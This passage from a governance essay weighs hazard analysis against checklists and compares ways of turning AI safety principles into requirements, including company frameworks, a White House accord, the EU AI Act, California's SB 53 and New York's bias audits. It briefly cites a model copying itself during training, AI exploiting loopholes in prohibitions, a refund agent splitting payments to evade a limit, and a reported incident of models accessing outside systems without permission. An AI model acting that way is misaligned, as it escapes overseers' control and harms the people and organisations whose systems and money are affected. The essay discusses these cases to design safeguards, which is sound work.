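These are sensible questions, but some of them can't be answered well without an analysis. To decide whether a system could cause multiple deaths, somebody has to work out how it might do so. An employee with ten minutes to complete the form will probably rely on intuition, and a researcher who wants to start a project has a reason to be optimistic. These lists also have less evidence behind them than a chemical checklist, which can draw on decades of accidents, because they cover catastrophes that have not happened. They are probably most useful for deciding which projects need a closer look.

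A company that finds STPA too demanding can start with *bow tie analysis*, as Koessler and Schuett recommend. A team writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Between them, the team adds the controls that should prevent the event or limit the damage. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a model copies itself during training. Restricting its access to other hardware might prevent this, while software that searches for copies might limit the consequences. The method is quick, but it ignores interactions between causes, so they suggest using STPA for the more complex problems.

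### When a hazard analysis is only paperwork

Defenders of checklists can fairly reply that hazard analyses fail too. In July 2025, more than 30 years after the process safety rule took effect, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published an article on ten common failings. Some teams write "potential overpressurization" without saying how high the pressure could go. A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure may only bulge, while one at 3.5 times will almost certainly fail catastrophically. Others dismiss a serious accident as "double jeopardy" because it would require several independent failures, although disasters rarely have a single cause. Teams also overlook human error, hold meetings without the people who operate the plant, and fail to carry out their own recommendations.

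The article doesn't estimate how often these failings occur. Several concern records and follow-up, such as leaving out a previous incident or a change to the equipment. A checklist for reviewing the finished analysis could catch these, but it could do little about a team that refuses to consider two failures happening at once.

In a much worse case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The government published *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, in 2009.

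The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to identify this kind of danger. It cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to passages of the inquiry quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's executive summary, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains what went wrong. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many. One of these was hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, which the ministry's own team later classed as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise.

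The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in its safety case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that very few of them even knew it existed. He criticised military safety cases in general for their length and obscure language, and for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for operators and maintenance staff, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

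The Nimrod case is good evidence that a long analysis can give false assurance, but it doesn't show that a checklist would have been better. Somebody had noticed hazard H73, since it already had a number, but nobody then assessed it properly or made sure it was resolved. Asking at the handover how many hazards were still open might have revealed the problem, if the ministry had compared the answer with the hazard log. But if a checklist had replaced the whole analysis, the same people would have completed it, still believing that the aircraft was safe.

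### What if nobody can specify the system?

Checklists and hazard analyses both assume that engineers understand the system fairly well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that engineers will not understand artificial general intelligence (AGI) that well. His example of AGI is an AI system that could found and run an innovative company on its own.

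Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built equipment for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what it had to do and what conditions it would face. Engineers doing this kind of work also have detailed models that predict a device's performance from the properties of its parts. They compare the predictions with measurements from many tests, because a mismatch can reveal something nobody had considered. The equipment worked on its first flight, although the team could not test it near the sun beforehand.

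Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that runs a company. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, even he did not know how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AI in that role would be valuable because it did things its owners could not have described in advance.

One way round this is to specify only what the AI must not do, for instance by requiring it to obey the law. Byrnes answers that an AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it reliably follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Engineers don't yet know how to guarantee that an AI will follow either the letter or the spirit. The same argument applies to checklists.

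Several readers replied that this gives up too much. One pointed out that STPA does not require analysts to describe everything a system should do, only the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. This is largely right, and it explains why the shop can analyse its refund agent without predicting every sentence the agent might write. But the shop also knows every way the agent can move money. An AI that runs a company could open new accounts, hire people and write new software, so the analysts' diagram of who controls what would soon be out of date.

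Another reader noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models. A third proposed making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack. Byrnes agrees that the proposal could work in familiar conditions, but compares it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there could still fail in cold rain.

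Other replies relied on protection outside the model. If only a small share of AI systems misbehave, the rest could monitor them. That works best if the systems fail independently, but copies of one model may share the same flaw. Engineers could also build a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, which is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering even if the AI is not. The switch seems worth having, but somebody must decide to use it in time, and it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

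Byrnes still regards rigorous engineering methods like these as the minimum for AGI, which would have to work the first time it had a chance to take power irreversibly. Nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. The argument doesn't support replacing hazard analysis with a checklist, since a checklist depends even more on earlier experience. It is also a weak argument against hazard analysis for the refund agent, because the shop can say exactly what must never happen to its money and enforce this with conventional software.

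### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Two independent analyses of the same system make it possible to estimate how many hazards an analysis missed, which nobody can count directly. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. Team B found 10 of team A's 20 hazards, or half. If team B finds half of all hazards, its 15 must be half of the total, so the total is about 30. In symbols, with a and b for the two teams' counts, m for the number in common and N for the total:

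m ÷ a = b ÷ N, so N = (a × b) ÷ m = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together, the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so they probably missed about five.

The estimate is reliable only if both teams study the same version of the system without sharing their findings, someone can tell when two descriptions refer to the same hazard, and all hazards are about equally easy to find. Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. With 12 hazards in common, it would be two missed hazards, and with eight it would be about ten.

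The least realistic assumption is that all hazards are equally easy to find, and it usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose the system really has 60 hazards, of which 10 are so obvious that every team finds them. Of the 50 obscure ones, team A finds 10 and team B finds five. If they find these at random, there is about a 31% chance that none of the obscure hazards appears on both lists. The counts would then be 20, 15 and 10, as before, but the teams would have missed 35 hazards instead of five.

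A shared checklist causes the same error. If both teams use one, they will find the hazards it lists and overlook the rest, so their results will agree closely and the estimated number of missed hazards will be close to zero. Teams that use different methods can cause the opposite error, because they look in different places and agree less often. In the car study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA and STPA together found 30 hazards. The formula gives (19 × 22) ÷ 11 = 38, which may be too high because the two methods look in different places.

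A similar comparison could test whether a particular checklist is good enough to replace an analysis. A trade association could ask one team at each of ten shops to use its checklist for refund agents, and a second team to carry out STPA without seeing the checklist. The serious hazards that only the STPA teams found would matter more than the total counts. Even if the STPA teams found no such hazards at any of the ten shops, the checklist could still miss something serious at about one shop in four, by the same calculation as for the shop's payment test. That might be acceptable for shops that sell phone cases and limit their losses in other ways. A company that trains frontier models has few similar systems to test a checklist on, and far more to lose if the checklist is incomplete.

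## Who should turn principles into requirements: companies, standards bodies or the law?

The online shop chose its own £200 refund limit and can change it at any time. A standards body or a legislature could set requirements for every shop, but it would have to decide how specific to make them. Lawyers and economists studied that choice long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The cost of interpretation

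A regulator can require something general, such as that AI systems be safe and secure, or something specific, such as a particular test before release. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls these approaches principle-based and rule-based regulation. There are many degrees between them. For example, "a person must approve large refunds" is more specific than "ensure human oversight" but less specific than "a person must approve refunds above £200".

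In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argues that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. His "standards" are roughly what AI governance calls principles. With a rule, the lawmaker does this work once, in advance. With a principle, every company has to do it, often with a lawyer's help, and a court does it again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply.

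The better choice then depends on how many companies have to apply the text. Suppose it costs a company £20,000 to work out what a principle requires of it, but only £2,000 to work out what a specific rule requires. Suppose also that the rule costs the regulator £900,000 more to write. If n companies apply it, the rule is cheaper overall when

n × (£20,000 − £2,000) > £900,000

which means more than 50 companies. Thousands of shops could use customer service agents, so a rule for them would save a great deal of repeated work. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and a rule for them would save just £216,000. If new kinds of model forced the regulator to rewrite the rule every year, the rule would have to save £900,000 a year to be worth it.

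These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a bad rule can do. A rule that requires the wrong test isn't worth having, even if it costs little. The calculation also assumes that companies pay for the interpretation, but a small company that can't afford £20,000 will probably guess what the principle means or ignore it.

Companies can game a rule by obeying its words while defeating its purpose, as when the refund agent splits a large payment in two. They can also game a principle by choosing whichever reading allows what they already wanted to do. Gaming a principle is harder to detect, because the regulator has to examine the company's reasoning as well as its records.

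Julia Black, a legal scholar who studies financial regulation, described further problems in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Principles are supposed to give firms flexibility, but firms that don't know what the regulator will accept may become cautious and copy one another. Firms won't take principles seriously unless the regulator enforces them, but if it punishes firms for readings they could not have predicted, they will ask for detailed rules instead. Black concluded that the approach depends on trust between firms and regulators. Britain's financial regulator was a leading user of principles-based regulation until the banking crisis. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principle-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

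### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers at first require frontier AI developers to follow high-level safety principles, and have regulators and third parties closely watch how they do so. They also want lawmakers to urgently build up regulators' expertise. As people learn which safety practices work, the law should probably become more specific.

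Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. These last two assumptions are in tension, because such a regulator may not notice when a company has chosen a reading of a principle that suits it. They think regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, which seems right, but judging practices still takes skilled staff. Without the close oversight they recommend, their proposal would amount to self-regulation.

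The argument for principles in frontier AI depends on developers being able to cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is a reasonable assumption for a company with a large legal department but not for the online shop, so the argument doesn't extend to most businesses that use AI.

Schuett and colleagues also accept that some requirements could already be rules. Good candidates are duties that don't depend on what the newest model can do, such as reporting an incident within a fixed number of days or naming the person who can stop a release. But a rule that specifies a test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date within months.

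### What companies promise to do

The quickest way for a company to turn principles into requirements is to write its own framework, and it needs no outside agreement to do so. Its engineers must run the evaluations the framework currently requires, but its executives can change those requirements. Independent assessors can give the framework a low score but can't make the company improve it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds some outside pressure. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with four layers of controls and audits. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor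 or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
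| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

These commitments are more specific than most AI principles, because an outsider could check whether a company has hired an auditor. But they set a deadline only for hiring the auditor, not for finishing an audit. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser too, but the adviser signed off the safety case without reading the main reports.

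The bigger gap is in what the auditors will assess. Under the accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If the company alone decides what it intends, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended.

One part of the accord is closer to a requirement, saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this provision to recent incidents, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An engineer could turn the provision into a list of permitted connections and a test that fails if the model makes any other.

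The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may later make sense. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That would at least give companies a common minimum, but they would still be writing their own requirements.

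### What standards bodies can add

A standards body brings together experts from companies, governments and other organisations to agree on a common text. The best-known standard for AI governance is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier can check whether the organisation meets the requirements.

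If the shop wanted a certificate, its staff would have to assess the refund agent's risks and possible effects on customers, choose controls, keep records, carry out internal audits and present the results to management. The standard lists 38 reference controls in an annex, and the shop could leave some out if it explained why. The standard does not set a maximum number of unapproved refunds or a measure of fairness. Banks, hospitals and shops can therefore all use it, but two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk.

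The European Union's *harmonised standards* have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it complies.

Writing these standards has taken much longer than lawmakers expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality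 management at providers of high-risk AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mainly concerns how a company organises its work.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of its duties, partly because the standards were missing. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers had agreed on general requirements fairly quickly because they left the difficult details to others. The work of writing rules, which Kaplow describes, still had to be done, and it led to years of delay.

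A standard on human oversight or bias includes value judgements, but the experts who write it do not answer to voters, and large companies can more easily pay staff to attend the meetings. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies a larger role in it, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Speed and openness may conflict, since consulting more people usually takes longer.

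### The EU's AI Act: a form and an open question

The Act already contains one requirement that would be easy to turn into a task for the refund agent. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A notice at the start of each conversation would meet this requirement. The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act's detailed rules on human oversight would not apply to it.

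Those provisions show how one law can mix principles and rules. For most high-risk systems, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. An engineer could build a stop button to meet the last requirement, but would still have to decide how to test whether overseers trust the system too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also sets a precise rule. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Regulators can easily check whether two people confirmed each match, but not how carefully they did so.

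The contrast is sharper for general-purpose models, such as the language model the shop buys access to. Their providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Most large Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. The code helps companies meet two quite different kinds of duty under the Act.

| | Model documentation | Systemic risk |
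|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Most providers of general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models |
| What the developer does | Fills in a standard form | Identifies severe risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable |
| Typical item | The number of parameters, or the computing power used in training | Whether the model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, and how badly |
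| Who decides what is good enough | The form mostly fixes what to provide | The provider, subject to challenge by the Commission |

An engineer with the right records can complete most of the form without making any value judgments. Some fields are less informative than they seem. For example, the provider has to describe how it looked for bias in its training data, but doesn't have to show that the method worked.

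The form would not work for systemic risks, because nobody could list the right answers in advance. The Code requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Providers must also look for other risks, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and justify those criteria in a report to the Commission's AI Office. This is close to a hazard analysis followed by a safety case, although the Code does not require STPA or any other particular method.

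Even this part of the Code includes some exact rules. Providers must report serious incidents by deadlines that range from two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. These deadlines don't depend on what a model can do, so they should go out of date slowly.

Other parts of the Code are becoming more specific as people try to apply them. The Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement using its wording, its purpose and practice in other safety-critical industries, then turns it into a detailed checklist. A checklist suits this requirement because a company either has someone in each role or it doesn't. The Code also requires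 providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which helps prevent them from holding the roles in name only.

The Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard, although the Commission presents the two as comparable. According to the European Parliament note, only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Enforcement has barely begun. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but it is too early to tell how it will treat a company whose assessment of a risk it finds unconvincing.

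### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

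The state makes the company's own text enforceable but leaves the company to decide what a good threshold is. An engineer who skips an evaluation that the framework requires could therefore put the company in breach of the law. This is a clever response to the regulator's lack of expertise, because officials can compare what a company did with what it promised without knowing the ideal test.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a precise pass mark. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders would then at least know about the change, whereas companies have sometimes made such changes quietly. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold, so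 bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

The routes differ in how much pressure they put on a company, but much less in who sets the limits.

| Route | Main task for a developer | Who sets the pass mark |
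|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Run the evaluations in the current version | The company |
| White House accord | Put controls in place and show them to an auditor | The company, unless the signatories agree on common standards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks and effects on people, and keep records | The company |
| EU harmonised standards | Follow the published procedures for quality management | Partly the standards bodies, once they finish the other standards |
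| EU Code of Practice | Complete the form and justify the systemic risk assessment | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| SB 53 | Follow the published framework and report incidents | The company, which must then keep to it |

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

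The law also specifies which measure to use, so engineers do not have to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, whereas Amsterdam's engineers did. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that auditors must calculate an *impact ratio*, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

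The law still left several choices open. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the choice of metrics, the coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but their complaints are plausible.

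Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules generally cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean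 that the employer is ignoring the law, that the law doesn't apply, or that the employer doesn't use such a tool.

The published results may also be misleading. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination in American employment cases. Most tools may really do that well, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover them, and nobody would have seen their figures.

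### Was the duty at fault, or its enforcement?

Defenders of the law can reply that the city barely enforced it. A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller strongly supports them. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

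That comparison was possible only because the duty was concrete enough for two sets of officials to look for the same documents and count what was missing. If the law had only told employers to hire fairly, the auditors would have had far more trouble showing that the department had missed anything.

Complaints were also a poor way to enforce this duty. Candidates who don't know that software has rejected them have no reason to complain, and the employers most likely to break the law are the ones that never told them. Random inspections of employers would avoid this problem.

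But better enforcement would not have fixed everything. To establish that the law covers an employer, an inspector has to find out how much weight recruiters gave to a score, which the recruiters may not know themselves. The law imposed a concrete duty to publish an audit but was vague about who had to do so. The frontier AI laws have nearly the opposite weakness. SB 53 defines who must comply by computing power and revenue, which leaves companies little room to argue, but it lets them decide most of the content of their safety work.

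The city could close much of the gap by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses such software and to explain any exemption it claims. An employer could still lie, but it could no longer avoid notice by publishing nothing. The city would have to decide separately whether to set a minimum impact ratio, because full compliance with the present law would only produce more published figures.

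New York's experience supports clear rules about who is covered and active inspection more than it supports a return to principles. It also suggests how to divide the work. The law is best placed to decide who must comply, what evidence they must keep and who can inspect it, because a company has little reason to impose these duties on itself. Standards bodies can agree on test methods that many companies would otherwise have to invent separately. The company often has to set the limits for a particular system, but it should have to justify them to someone who can reject them.

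For refund agents, a law could require every shop above a certain size to set a limit on automatic refunds, offer a human appeal to any customer whose claim the agent refuses, and keep the test results for inspectors. A standard could describe how to test the payment hold. The shop could still set its limit at £200, but it would no longer be allowed to remove the limit or deny refused customers an appeal.
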